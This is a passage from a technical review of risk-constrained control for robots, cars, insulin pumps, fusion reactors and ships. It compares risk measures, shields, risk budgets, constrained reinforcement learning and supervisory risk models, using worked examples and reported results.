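| Law invariance | equal distributions give equal ρ | only the costs and their probabilities matter |

Many roboticists measure risk as the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. This measure breaks monotonicity, because it can rate a controller as riskier than another even when its cost is never higher. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers over four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a variance multiplier of 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. A robot that minimises this measure would choose the second controller because its costs vary less, even though they are never lower than the first's.

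VaR is not subadditive. If three cars each have an independent 5% chance of crashing, no single car needs a deposit at the 90% level, but the fleet does, because the chance of at least one crash is about 14%. VaR can also fail to reflect a catastrophic loss. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 70% level, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and nearly seven billion for the second.

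CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but so do the plain mean and the worst case, so the axioms don't determine how cautious to be. Every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Such a measure also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. The CVaR over the worst 10% equals the highest possible mean loss if any outcome could be up to ten times as likely as the designer assumed. For the car at 15 m, the mean loss is highest when the probability of weak brakes rises from 5% to 50%, which again gives 2.5 m/s.

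A risk measure used for repeated decisions should also be time consistent. If one plan looks at least as safe as another in every state the robot may reach next, it should look at least as safe now. A CVaR of the final cost can violate this. Suppose a robot will end up in one of two rooms with equal probability. In one room the cost is certain to be 10. In the other it is 20 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The average over the worst two thirds of outcomes is 10 in either room, but it is 12.5 from the starting point, because the worst two thirds now include all of the 20s and 10s and none of the 0s. With a limit of 10, the robot would reject a plan that it would accept in both rooms. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, which restores consistency, but they concede that the result is harder to interpret.

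They also doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit low-level control. A humanoid robot cannot separate keeping its torso upright from holding its gaze on a target, so it is unclear what separate deposits would mean. The assumption that all costs are monetary is also questionable. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider a chemical plant that could explode. They find it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from the plant's yield when lives are at stake, so they give the risk its own limit.

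### Maximising reward under a risk limit

The standard model for repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. Geibel and Wysotzki add a set of error states in which a run ends. The risk ρ(x) of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches an error state when it starts from state x. The task is to

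maximise the expected reward, subject to ρ(x) ≤ ω for every state x of interest.

A large penalty for errors would also make a policy careful, but the designer would not know how much risk a given penalty leaves. Penalising variance does not work either, because a policy that heads straight for the error states can have as little variance in its reward as one that heads straight for the goal.

Their algorithm estimates the expected reward and the risk of every action. It can learn both the same way because the risk is the expected value of a signal that is 1 when the run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. It ranks actions by ξ × reward − risk. With ξ = 0, it finds the least risky policy, which shows whether the limit ω is attainable. It then raises ξ step by step until the risk in some state exceeds ω.

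They tested the algorithm on a 6-by-6 grid with error squares along two edges, where 21% of moves go astray, and set the risk limit ω at 0.13. A policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46 but broke the limit in two squares. The least risky policy had an average value of 0.442, only about 4% lower. The algorithm found a policy between the two that kept the limit in every non-error square. It is a heuristic, however, and may not converge.

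*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm for larger problems. At each step, RAlph grows a tree of possible futures, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, and a learned predictor estimates the further reward and risk at the tips of the tree. A linear program then finds the action probabilities that maximise the estimated reward while keeping the estimated risk within the limit. RAlph uses probabilities because choosing between actions at random can make use of a risk allowance that no single action matches. If one action is safe and another has a 10% risk, for example, a 5% limit allows RAlph to choose each with a probability of 50%.

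RAlph also updates the limit during the run. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and the robot takes an action that has a 50% chance of destroying it. If r is the risk over the rest of the run once the robot survives that action, the overall risk is ½ + ½r. Keeping this at 0.6 or less requires r ≤ 0.2, so the limit falls to 0.2 if the robot survives.

In the tests, forbidding all risk hurt performance. In a small maze with gold and traps, the average payoff was 40 with a limit of zero, 47 with a limit of 0.1 and 52 with a limit of 0.25. In another maze, a limit of zero made the robot circle through the same four squares until a random slip carried it towards the gold. With a limit of 0.1, RAlph failed in 6.2% of 1,000 runs in a maze with about 6.5 million states, while an older algorithm with the same limit failed in 65% of runs in a much smaller maze.

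RAlph stayed within its limit in all of these tests, but Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that using a learned predictor removes any formal guarantee. If RAlph finds no plan within the limit, it raises the limit to the lowest risk it can find and carries on.

### Probabilistic shields

A probabilistic shield applies a risk limit to individual actions. The version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a model of the environment to compute how likely each action is to lead to a safety violation. It blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a threshold, so the safest action is always allowed. The limit is relative because in some states every action is dangerous. For the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, a low absolute limit would forbid every action, including braking, but a relative limit still allows the car to brake.

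*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates such a shield on a grid where slippery squares lie near lava and the agent slips with probability 0.1. The chosen threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. Shielded agents scored well early in training and violated the safety rule only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to score reasonably well but kept violating the rule throughout training.

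The shield depends on its model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model from the agent's experience. Safety then conflicts with exploration, because the agent may have to try actions the shield would forbid in order to find out how dangerous they are.

### How small risks add up

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If each step has an independent 0.0001 probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the hour is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%. To keep the hourly risk at 1%, the limit per step would have to be about 0.00000028.

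Failures at different steps are seldom independent. If the only cause of failure is a fault that lasts the whole drive, the same steps may all fail together, and the hourly risk may be no more than 0.01%. A designer can therefore infer little about the risk of a drive from a limit on each step without knowing how the failures are related.

Standard probabilistic shields also do not keep the total probability of failure below a chosen number, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* points out. The paper proves that no shield can both guarantee such a bound and leave every safe policy unchanged.

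For example, suppose a trip has a total risk limit of 1%. The car is equally likely to go down either of two roads, and each road has a shortcut with a risk of 1.5%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the roads has a total risk of 0.75%, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it whichever road it is on has a total risk of 1.5%. When the car is on the left road, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. To guarantee the limit, it has to block at least one of the shortcuts in advance, which interferes with a policy that takes only that shortcut and is within the limit.

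### Risk budgets

A risk budget solves this problem by making the remaining allowance part of the state. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with the expected cost that the agent may still incur from there, with later costs counting for less. The policy chooses a budget for each possible next state, and these budgets must average approximately the budget before the step. On the two roads, the policy could assign 2% to the left and nothing to the right, which averages 1% and allows the shortcut on the left.

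*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar extended state and proves that the limit holds during training and in use, without ruling out the best safe policy. The proof requires a finite model whose safety-related transitions are known. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also carries the remaining safety budget from step to step.

In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) apply a risk budget to a barrier filter, which limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. Their car has to pass pedestrians whose positions are known only roughly. Requiring zero risk at every step could leave the filter with no permitted action, so they let it break the barrier condition by a limited amount, called slack, and penalise that slack.

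Let r be the amount by which an action satisfies the barrier condition, so that a negative r means a violation. The margin then obeys

h(next) ≥ μ h(now) + c r,

where μ is slightly below 1 and c is a small positive constant. A step is good if r is at least a chosen δ, and bad otherwise. Even on a bad step, r may not fall below −ν, where ν is the cap on slack. Chang and colleagues allow one bad step in any five. The worst case is four good steps followed by the bad one, because the credit from the good steps has had time to fade. The margin is still at or above zero after the fifth step if

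ν ≤ δ (μ + μ² + μ³ + μ⁴).

At 50 steps a second, μ is about 0.98, which gives a cap of 3.8 for δ = 1, the value they used. The certificate covers only the end of a window that began in a safe state, so with these settings the car could come about 8 cm closer than its 3 m minimum partway through.

The car normally uses an ordinary barrier filter with slack. When the budget runs out, it switches to a stricter filter, which samples possible positions of the car and the pedestrians and limits the CVaR over the worst 5%. A second version switches only if the optimisation program also reports that it has found no solution. In the hardest simulated setting, with three pedestrians and position errors of up to 5 m in each direction, 300 runs gave these results:

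| Filter | Successful runs | Average closest distance | Average path error | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| Strict CVaR at every step | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Budget, switches when it runs out | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |
| Budget, also waits for a failed solution | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |

The budgeted filters came close to the success rate of the strict filter, with smaller detours and less than half the computing time. Across the test scenarios, they used CVaR on only about 1–3% of steps. The comparison with the ordinary barrier is less informative because that filter treated the noisy positions as exact. Distances and path errors also exclude failed runs. The certificate assumes that the filter stays within the slack cap at every step, but the program returned no solution on about 16% of steps. The success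 rates are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, though they come only from simulation.

### Learning how much risk to take

A strict fixed risk level can bring a robot to a halt in a dense crowd, and a loose one can cause collisions. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy adjust the level. At each step, a neural network proposes a movement, along with a risk level and some extra clearance for each nearby obstacle. A CVaR barrier filter then makes the smallest correction to the movement that satisfies these limits. The risk levels for the three nearest obstacles must add up to a fixed total, so the network can accept more risk from one only by accepting less from another. The network learns with the filter in place because the filter is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in the network's output would alter the corrected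 movement.

In 500 simulated trips among 20 moving obstacles, DiffCVaR reached the goal 97.0% of the time. The next best method, BarrierNet, reached 83.2%. It is also trained together with its filter, but it ignores uncertainty in how the obstacles move. Adding a CVaR filter to an ordinary policy after training raised its success rate only from 58.2% to 65.0%. With 30 obstacles, more than in its training, DiffCVaR still succeeded in 88.2% of trips.

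Wang and colleagues also tested versions with some parts fixed or removed. With fixed risk levels and fixed clearance, the success rate was 84.8%. Adapting only the risk levels raised it to 85.4%, and adapting only the clearance raised it to 92.0%. The same network design without a filter reached 80.4%, compared with 58.2% for the ordinary policy. Much of the improvement therefore comes from how the network represents the crowd and from adaptive clearance. Adaptive risk levels add five percentage points when the clearance also adapts, but only 0.6 points when it is fixed.

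The paper also shows that if the total risk per step is at most β, the probability of staying safe for a whole trip of K steps is at least (1 − β)ᴷ. The tests used β = 0.5 and ten steps a second, so this bound falls to 0.1% after one second. A tighter version also falls close to zero within a typical trip. To guarantee 99% safety over 70 steps, β would have to be about 0.00014, and Wang and colleagues report no tests near that level. Their simulator also gave the filter the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate. When no action satisfies the constraints, the implementation relaxes them, and the bound does not cover those steps. The 97% is therefore a success rate observed in simulation, and the paper's bounds give no useful guarantee of it.

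### Failures concentrated in rare conditions

A serious objection to a stated failure rate is that it permits a policy that always fails in some rare condition. For example, if it snows on one drive in a thousand, a policy that crashes on every snowy drive but never otherwise meets a limit of 0.1% per drive.

Replacing the failure rate with a CVaR does not solve this, because in an average over the worst 10% of drives, the snowy ones have a weight of only 1%. The designer could average over a much smaller fraction of drives, but would then need far more data to estimate the average.

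Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation is a better answer because their limit applies from every state of interest. If the state includes the weather, a policy that is certain to crash in snow breaks the limit as soon as snow falls. RAlph limits the risk only from the starting state. If such a limit is 0.1% for the whole drive and the policy takes no risk in dry weather, the entire allowance is left for snowy drives, and the limit permits a crash on every one of them.

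When each state has its own limit, no action can meet a low limit in some states, such as the car at 8 m. The controller then needs another rule, such as choosing the least risky action. The designer also has to know which conditions to distinguish, and the sensors have to detect them. A worst-case filter that assumes weak enough braking protects the car in snow, however rare snow is, but it also makes the car drive on dry roads as if they were covered in snow. A designer can combine a budget for the whole trip with separate limits for the conditions the car can recognise. But if the designer never thought of snow, or the car cannot detect it, a policy that crashes on every snowy drive could still meet the budget and the limits.

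## The case for building caution into the policy's own choices

A filter and the policy it guards can work against each other. In the earlier example of a car with an unlatched filter, the policy kept proposing to hold its speed, so the brakes came on, released and came on again. The filter prevented the crash, but the policy still had no incentive to slow down. Supporters of trained-in caution would add that incentive by penalizing collisions during training, so that the policy can learn to ease off 20 m from the wall or take a road that doesn't lead to it.

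The argument for building caution into the policy rests on how reinforcement learning ranks actions. The policy learns to prefer the action with the highest total reward over the rest of the run, so a danger ten seconds away can change what it does now. A typical filter checks only whether a safe way out will still exist after the next action. It also ignores the task, so it doesn't account for how much a detour would set the task back. Gao and colleagues note that a policy trained under a safety constraint proposes fewer unsafe actions and relies less on run-time intervention.

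But such training does not always produce foresight. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), an image-and-language model scores scenes for safety while a policy trains, and the paper's title describes the result as "safety gains without anticipation".

### Training under a cost budget

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost, kept separate from the reward, to the Markov decision process described earlier. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Write J_R for the expected total reward of a run, J_C for its expected total cost, and d for the cost budget. The task is to

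maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d.

A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost and budget, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sets out.

Most methods turn the budget into a price. Training adjusts the policy to increase

J_R − λ (J_C − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of runs, the algorithm also updates the price:

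λ ← max { 0, λ + η (average cost − d) }.

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 2 collisions per run, η is 0.1, and λ starts at zero. The policy at first ignores collisions and averages 12 per run, so λ rises to 1, and each collision now cancels one point of reward. If the average falls to 5, λ rises to 1.3. It keeps rising as long as the average exceeds the budget. If the policy becomes too cautious and averages only 1 collision, λ falls by 0.1.

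A designer who fixes the penalty weight in advance has to guess it. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that if the guess is poor, training can keep favouring high-reward runs that exceed the cost budget. The Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight automatically, but it reacts only after the cost has changed, so the weight and the policy's behaviour can oscillate.

The multiplier also depends on an accurate measurement of the average cost. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows this with models that answer questions about images, not robots. Training had a 10% budget for harmful answers and another 10% budget for refusing harmless requests. The scoring program overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, more than the whole budget, so the multiplier could keep rising even if the model never refused wrongly. On adversarial prompts, the rate of harmful answers was 8.9% without a budget, 7.6% with the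 uncorrected scorer and 4.8% with the corrected one. A collision detector with a similar bias could distort a robot's training in the same way.

### Robots that follow written instructions

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a cost budget to a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The policy controls a simulated robot that moves through furnished homes to find, pick up or fetch objects. The homes contain narrow corners, closely packed fragile items, objects balanced on edges, and dangerous equipment such as lit stoves. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. The paper sets the budget at 20% of the cost that the same kind of policy incurred after training for task success alone. For finding objects, the budget was about 2.3 violations per run.

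The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run for three ways of training:

| Task | Task success only | Fixed penalty for violations | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

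Across the three tasks, the budget cut violations by 83.58% compared with training for success alone. Zhang and colleagues report that success rose by 3.85%, or about three percentage points. They also tried a range of fixed penalties, but none that kept violations within the limit matched the adaptive multiplier's success rate. The fixed penalty in the table made the robot worse at two of the three tasks, so punishing violations does not by itself explain the budget's advantage. The robot trained with the budget still committed nearly two violations per search on average, which the budget allowed.

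In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that a Lagrangian penalty makes the policy too cautious because it applies even in states where the robot is in no danger. Their method trains a second network to estimate the worst safety margin the robot will reach from a given state, as in the reachability calculation. Training improves only the task reward in states where this estimate is well above zero, and only the estimated margin in all other states. After training, the policy runs without the second network or a filter.

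They compared the result with SafeVLA and with a barrier-function filter placed on a fixed policy, which makes their experiment a rare direct test of trained caution against a run-time filter. Success here means reaching the goal without a single violation:

| Simulated task | No safety training | SafeVLA | Run-time filter | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.7 | 18%, cost 1.3 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
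| Driving a small robot indoors | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 38%, cost 12.1 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Finding objects in a home | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.8 | 24%, cost 1.2 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Fetching objects in a home | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 9.0 | 18%, cost 6.3 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 29%, cost 6.8 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

The filter had a lower cost than SafeVLA on every task but succeeded less often on four of the five. In home navigation, it nearly halved the success rate of the policy it guarded, as supporters of trained caution would predict. ShieldVLA succeeded most often on every task, and the filter had a lower cost than ShieldVLA only in home navigation. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the reductions in their results average about 47%.

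A further test on the small indoor robot used the same second network as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The cost was 7.8, close to ShieldVLA's 6.9, but the success rate was only 33%, compared with ShieldVLA's 54%. Most of the drop in cost therefore comes from the network's estimate of danger, and most of the gain in success comes from applying the penalty only in dangerous states. Even so, about half of ShieldVLA's runs across the five tasks failed or involved a violation, and on the car task two thirds did.

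### Rare disasters within an average

An average cost budget, like the stated failure rate in the previous section, can permit rare disasters. For example, a budget of 0.1 collisions per run allows ten collisions on one run in a hundred and none on the others. Gao and colleagues stress that an average budget guarantees nothing about a single run and cannot certify a single action. Sampling errors in training can even cause the policy to exceed the budget on average.

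In the test results that Zhang and colleagues plotted, no run of the budgeted policy had a cost above 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth of the highest for the policy trained for success alone. They also gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. In those tests, the budgeted policy had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained for success alone, which kept colliding with things while making no progress. The budgeted robot tended to explore carefully for a while and then stop.

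These results show that a policy trained to meet a budget on average can avoid a long tail of terrible runs. Such a tail could still occur in other cases, because the budget does not rule it out and the researchers tested only the conditions they thought to simulate.

### Penalties and limits at run time

A designer can also bias a policy's choices while the machine is running. Suppose a policy is choosing among three actions. A has a reward of 10 and a 2% risk of failure, B has a reward of 8 and a risk of 0.1%, and C has a reward of 3 and no risk. The controller scores each action by its reward minus a weight times its risk:

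| Action | Reward | Risk | Score with weight 50 | Score with weight 200 | Within a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 9 | 6 | no |
| B | 8 | 0.1% | 7.95 | 7.8 | yes |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |

The controller picks A at a weight of 50 and B at a weight of 200, switching at about 105. It would pick C only at a weight above 5,000. A hard limit of 1% excludes A at any weight.

Critics of penalties object that a weight does not fix any level of risk, and they are right when the aim is to guarantee one. If A's reward rose from 10 to 12, its score with a weight of 200 would be 8, and the controller would pick A again. A designer who chose 200 to keep the risk below 1% would then miss that target. But a weight is the right tool if the designer can say how much reward one failure should cancel. A weight of 200 sets that amount at 200 points, and a hard limit would sometimes rule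 out an action whose extra reward more than offsets its added risk at that weight.

An average budget falls between the two. If the controller faces the same choice many times and must keep its average risk at 1%, it can pick A about 47% of the time and B the rest. Training with a Lagrange multiplier would find a suitable weight, but the policy would still take the 2% risk nearly half the time.

### Gating actions by their predicted risk

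In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a penalty, a bias and a hard limit in one controller for machines that cannot observe everything that matters. An insulin pump, for example, measures blood glucose but not the meal the patient has just eaten. The usual remedy is to maintain a probability for every possible hidden state and plan with all of them, which takes a lot of computation. Their controller instead summarises its recent observations and actions (the last eight steps in the glucose tests) and predicts each possible action's risk ρ of a safety violation in the near future.

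Several networks, five by default, then estimate the long-run value of each action. Write Q⁺ for the highest of these estimates and Q⁻ for the lowest. The controller uses the risk to mix them:

Q = (1 − ρ) Q⁺ + ρ Q⁻.

If the estimates for an action range from 4 to 12, its value is 11.8 at a risk of 2% and 10 at a risk of 25%. The controller then discards every action whose risk exceeds a limit, 25% by default. From the remaining actions, called the admissible set, it picks the one with the highest Q. If the set is empty, it picks the action with the lowest predicted risk.

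When all five networks agree, Q⁺ equals Q⁻, so the risk makes no difference to the value under the mixing rule. A confident but dangerous action then loses value only through the penalty for predicted risk that Liu and colleagues also subtract from the reward in training. That penalty is the only safeguard against the action when the risk is below the limit of 0.25.

They tested the controller on simulated adults and adolescents with diabetes, choosing an insulin dose every three minutes. After a month of training for each patient, they measured 14 days of control. The figures are percentages of time with blood glucose in the target range, below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL:

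| Controller | Adults: in range | Low | High | Adolescents: in range | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical feedback (PID) | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| PPO with safety measures | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Planning over hidden states | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
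| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

Risk gating kept patients in range longest and needed about 4 ms per decision, compared with 62 ms for planning over hidden states. But adults spent almost twice as long with low glucose with it as they did under PPO, about an hour a day instead of half an hour. Low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose, and it is the one the risk limit is meant to prevent. The results also varied widely between patients, so a lead of 1.6 percentage points over classical feedback in adults means little.

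The second test was simulated navigation around hazards. On one task, risk gating had a reward of 5.4 and a cost of 37, compared with 11.4 and 110 for PPO and 8.1 and 90 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Another constrained method had a cost of only 6 but a slightly negative reward. Risk gating had the best ratio of reward to cost on this task and on a second one, but on both tasks some other method had a lower cost, and even the best ratio can come with an unacceptable cost. The multiplier had little effect here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' results, so the success of Lagrangian training on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another.

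Liu and colleagues also checked the glucose risk predictor. On 98% of steps, it put the risk on the same side of the 0.25 limit as a later calculation from the actual glucose readings. That calculation used the controller's own risk formula, so the agreement does not show that the formula captures medical danger. When they varied the weight of the training penalty, reward and cost neither rose nor fell steadily, which supports the critics of penalty weights. They set both the weight and the limit by hand.

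### Remembering past failures

Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, biases a robot away from situations that resemble its earlier accidents. When a training run ends in a fall or collision, the system stores the last few steps. Later, the policy proposes several actions, usually 5 or 10, and the system looks up the worst remembered failures that began from similar states. It scores each action by

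distance from the remembered failures − weight × predicted risk,

and carries out the action with the highest score. The score contains no task reward. The robot still makes progress because all the candidates come from its own policy.

Miao added this memory to three standard learning algorithms on four simulated walking and running tasks, and it made learning 33% more efficient on average. In one test, a simulated humanoid lasted 829 of a possible 1,000 steps early in training, compared with 431 without the memory. A two-legged robot trained with it also climbed real stairs with 10 cm steps. If the system treated too many past states as similar, the robot became over-cautious and earned less reward.

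The memory shaped the robot's choices during training, and the tests measured reward and learning speed, not how often the finished policy fails. Miao's results are therefore evidence that failures are useful training data, but they don't show that the memory would limit risk in a deployed robot. The memory also offers no protection against a kind of accident the robot has never had.

### A threshold in a fusion reactor

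An influential earlier example comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak holds hot gas, called plasma, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. High pressure produces more fusion power but can trigger a tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces break and the plasma may collapse. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to avoid the instability at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The policy set the heating power and part of the plasma's shape.

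A separate neural network predicted the likelihood T of an instability 25 ms ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the policy received a reward equal to the normalised plasma pressure if T was below a threshold k, and k − T otherwise. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, for example, the reward was 2 at T = 0.49 but −0.01 at T = 0.51. The policy therefore learned to prioritise keeping T below the threshold over raising the pressure, although nothing enforced the threshold at run time.

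Seo and colleagues ran one experiment with each of three thresholds:

- With k = 0.7, the policy pushed the pressure up early. The predicted likelihood rose to about 0.7 and stayed there, but the plasma lasted until the planned end.
- With k = 0.5, the policy kept the likelihood just below the threshold. The plasma lasted until the planned end and recovered its pressure.
- With k = 0.2, the policy kept the likelihood very low for 5 s. A large instability then appeared at 5.5 s and ended the run.

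The most cautious policy failed because it could not reduce the heating power below a minimum that the operators had set for an unrelated reason. The network predicted the instability 300 ms in advance, but the heating was already at this minimum when the policy tried to reduce it. The training had not included the minimum, so the policy had never learned to avoid situations in which it would need less power. A single run per threshold cannot establish which threshold is best, but this failure illustrates the danger of adding a limit that was absent from training, even when each part works as intended.

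### When the policy itself is wrong

The most serious objection to trained caution is that no independent safeguard remains if the policy is wrong. *VLSA* (2025) raises this objection to SafeVLA, whose run-time safety depends entirely on the policy's outputs. The multiplier adjusts the penalty for collisions only during training, so nothing increases that penalty if the robot later enters a kind of room it never saw in training.

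Zhang and colleagues' own tests show that the caution depends on the training scenes. When they trained the same system in simple one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost on the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Changing the colours of a scene raised the cost of fetching an object from about 9 to 15, although most other changes had smaller effects. In Tayal and Nambi's tests on the small indoor robot, new colours and lighting raised SafeVLA's cost from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. They found that ShieldVLA held up better on other tasks. They attribute this to its safety network steering the robot into recovery sooner, but that explanation is doubtful because the network does not run after training.

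Risk gating partly answers the objection because its limit applies at every decision. But its risk predictor learns from the same data as the networks that estimate the value of actions, and uses the same summary of recent history. If that summary omits a meal or an obstacle, the predictor and the networks can both be wrong at once. The satellite receiver on Cofer's taxiing aircraft offered better protection because it did not depend on the camera.

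A designer can train a cautious policy and also put a separate filter behind it. The policy would then handle most dangers early and smoothly, and the filter would act only when the policy failed. Because the filter would seldom act in ordinary use, engineers would have to provoke failures to test it, as Cofer's team did with its badly trained network.

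## The case for managing risk across the whole operation

A filter and a cautious policy both choose one action at a time. Suppose a ship's only running engine fails in a narrow channel while the wind blows the ship towards rocks. There may be no good action left for either to choose. An hour earlier, the ship could have started a second engine or stayed farther offshore. Supporters of operational risk management therefore argue that risk should be managed across the whole operation rather than one action at a time. They want the machine to keep a running estimate of its risk and to change its speed, operating mode or mission before an emergency develops. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues write in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* that risk control should avoid the need to activate any contingency system.

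In the example of the car in the rain, the filter still assumes dry-road braking. A risk manager that detects the rain could correct the filter's assumed braking to 3 m/s² and lower the car's top speed to about 7.7 m/s, so that the car can again stop in 10 m.

A machine that tracks its situation can also be less cautious, because the danger of a fault depends on what the machine is doing. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag. Failure to inflate on demand matters only in a collision, while inflating for no reason is worse when a person is steering than when the car drives itself. A system that tracks such differences can keep operating with a fault that is harmless for now, whereas one designed for the worst case would have to stop.

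### From hazards to a network of causes

Utne and colleagues build their risk model in two phases. The first is a hazard analysis called systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), which attributes accidents to failures of control as well as to broken parts. The analysts describe the machine and its controllers, list the hazardous events and the constraints that would prevent them, work out which control actions could violate those constraints, and then look for the causes. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller omits it when needed, gives it when dangerous, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For the ship in the channel, starting the second engine only after the first has failed would be too late. The causes might include unnoticed engine wear.

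In the second phase, the causes become nodes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. Sensor readings set the states of some nodes, and the network recalculates the probabilities for the rest.

A small network for the ship, with invented figures, shows how this works. One engine in ten is worn. A worn engine has a 2% chance of failing in the next hour and a sound one has a 0.1% chance. A vibration alarm sounds for 80% of worn engines and 5% of sound ones. If the engine fails, the ship runs aground with a probability of 50% in a strong onshore wind and 5% in calm weather. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the engine is worn becomes

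(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

The chance of engine failure is then 0.64 × 2% + 0.36 × 0.1%, or about 1.3%, and in a strong onshore wind the chance of grounding is 0.66% an hour. With no alarm and calm weather, the chance of grounding is about 0.007% an hour, roughly ninety times lower. Nothing has gone wrong yet in either case, and the ship may be miles from the nearest rock.

### Weighing risk against cost, or capping it

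The controller now needs a rule for acting on this number. It can add the expected cost of an accident to the cost of operation and choose the cheapest option, or it can choose the cheapest option whose risk stays below a cap. Suppose that running one engine costs €1,000 an hour and running two costs €1,600, that the second engine cuts the risk of grounding to a tenth, and that a grounding costs €1 million:

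| Conditions | Engines | Grounding risk per hour | Operating cost plus expected loss | Within a 0.1% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no alarm | one | 0.007% | €1,072 | yes |
| Calm, no alarm | two | 0.0007% | €1,607 | yes |
| Onshore wind, alarm | one | 0.66% | €7,580 | no |
| Onshore wind, alarm | two | 0.066% | €2,258 | yes |

Under both rules, the ship runs one engine in calm weather and two in the wind. If the designer sets the cost of a grounding at only €50,000, the weighing rule selects one engine even in the wind, because the total cost is €1,329 with one engine and €1,633 with two. The cap still requires two. The rules differ in the same way as a penalty and a hard limit on a policy's actions, but here the decisions last for hours.

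These rules are two of four ways in which a risk model's output can enter a controller:

- The model can make the decision directly, for example through a table that assigns an action to each level of risk.
- Its output can be an input to an optimisation that also counts fuel, time or mission value.
- Its output can act as a constraint on the controller, or tighten and loosen a constraint that is already there, such as the minimum distance to other traffic.
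- Its output can mark dangerous areas on a map, so that an ordinary route planner avoids them.

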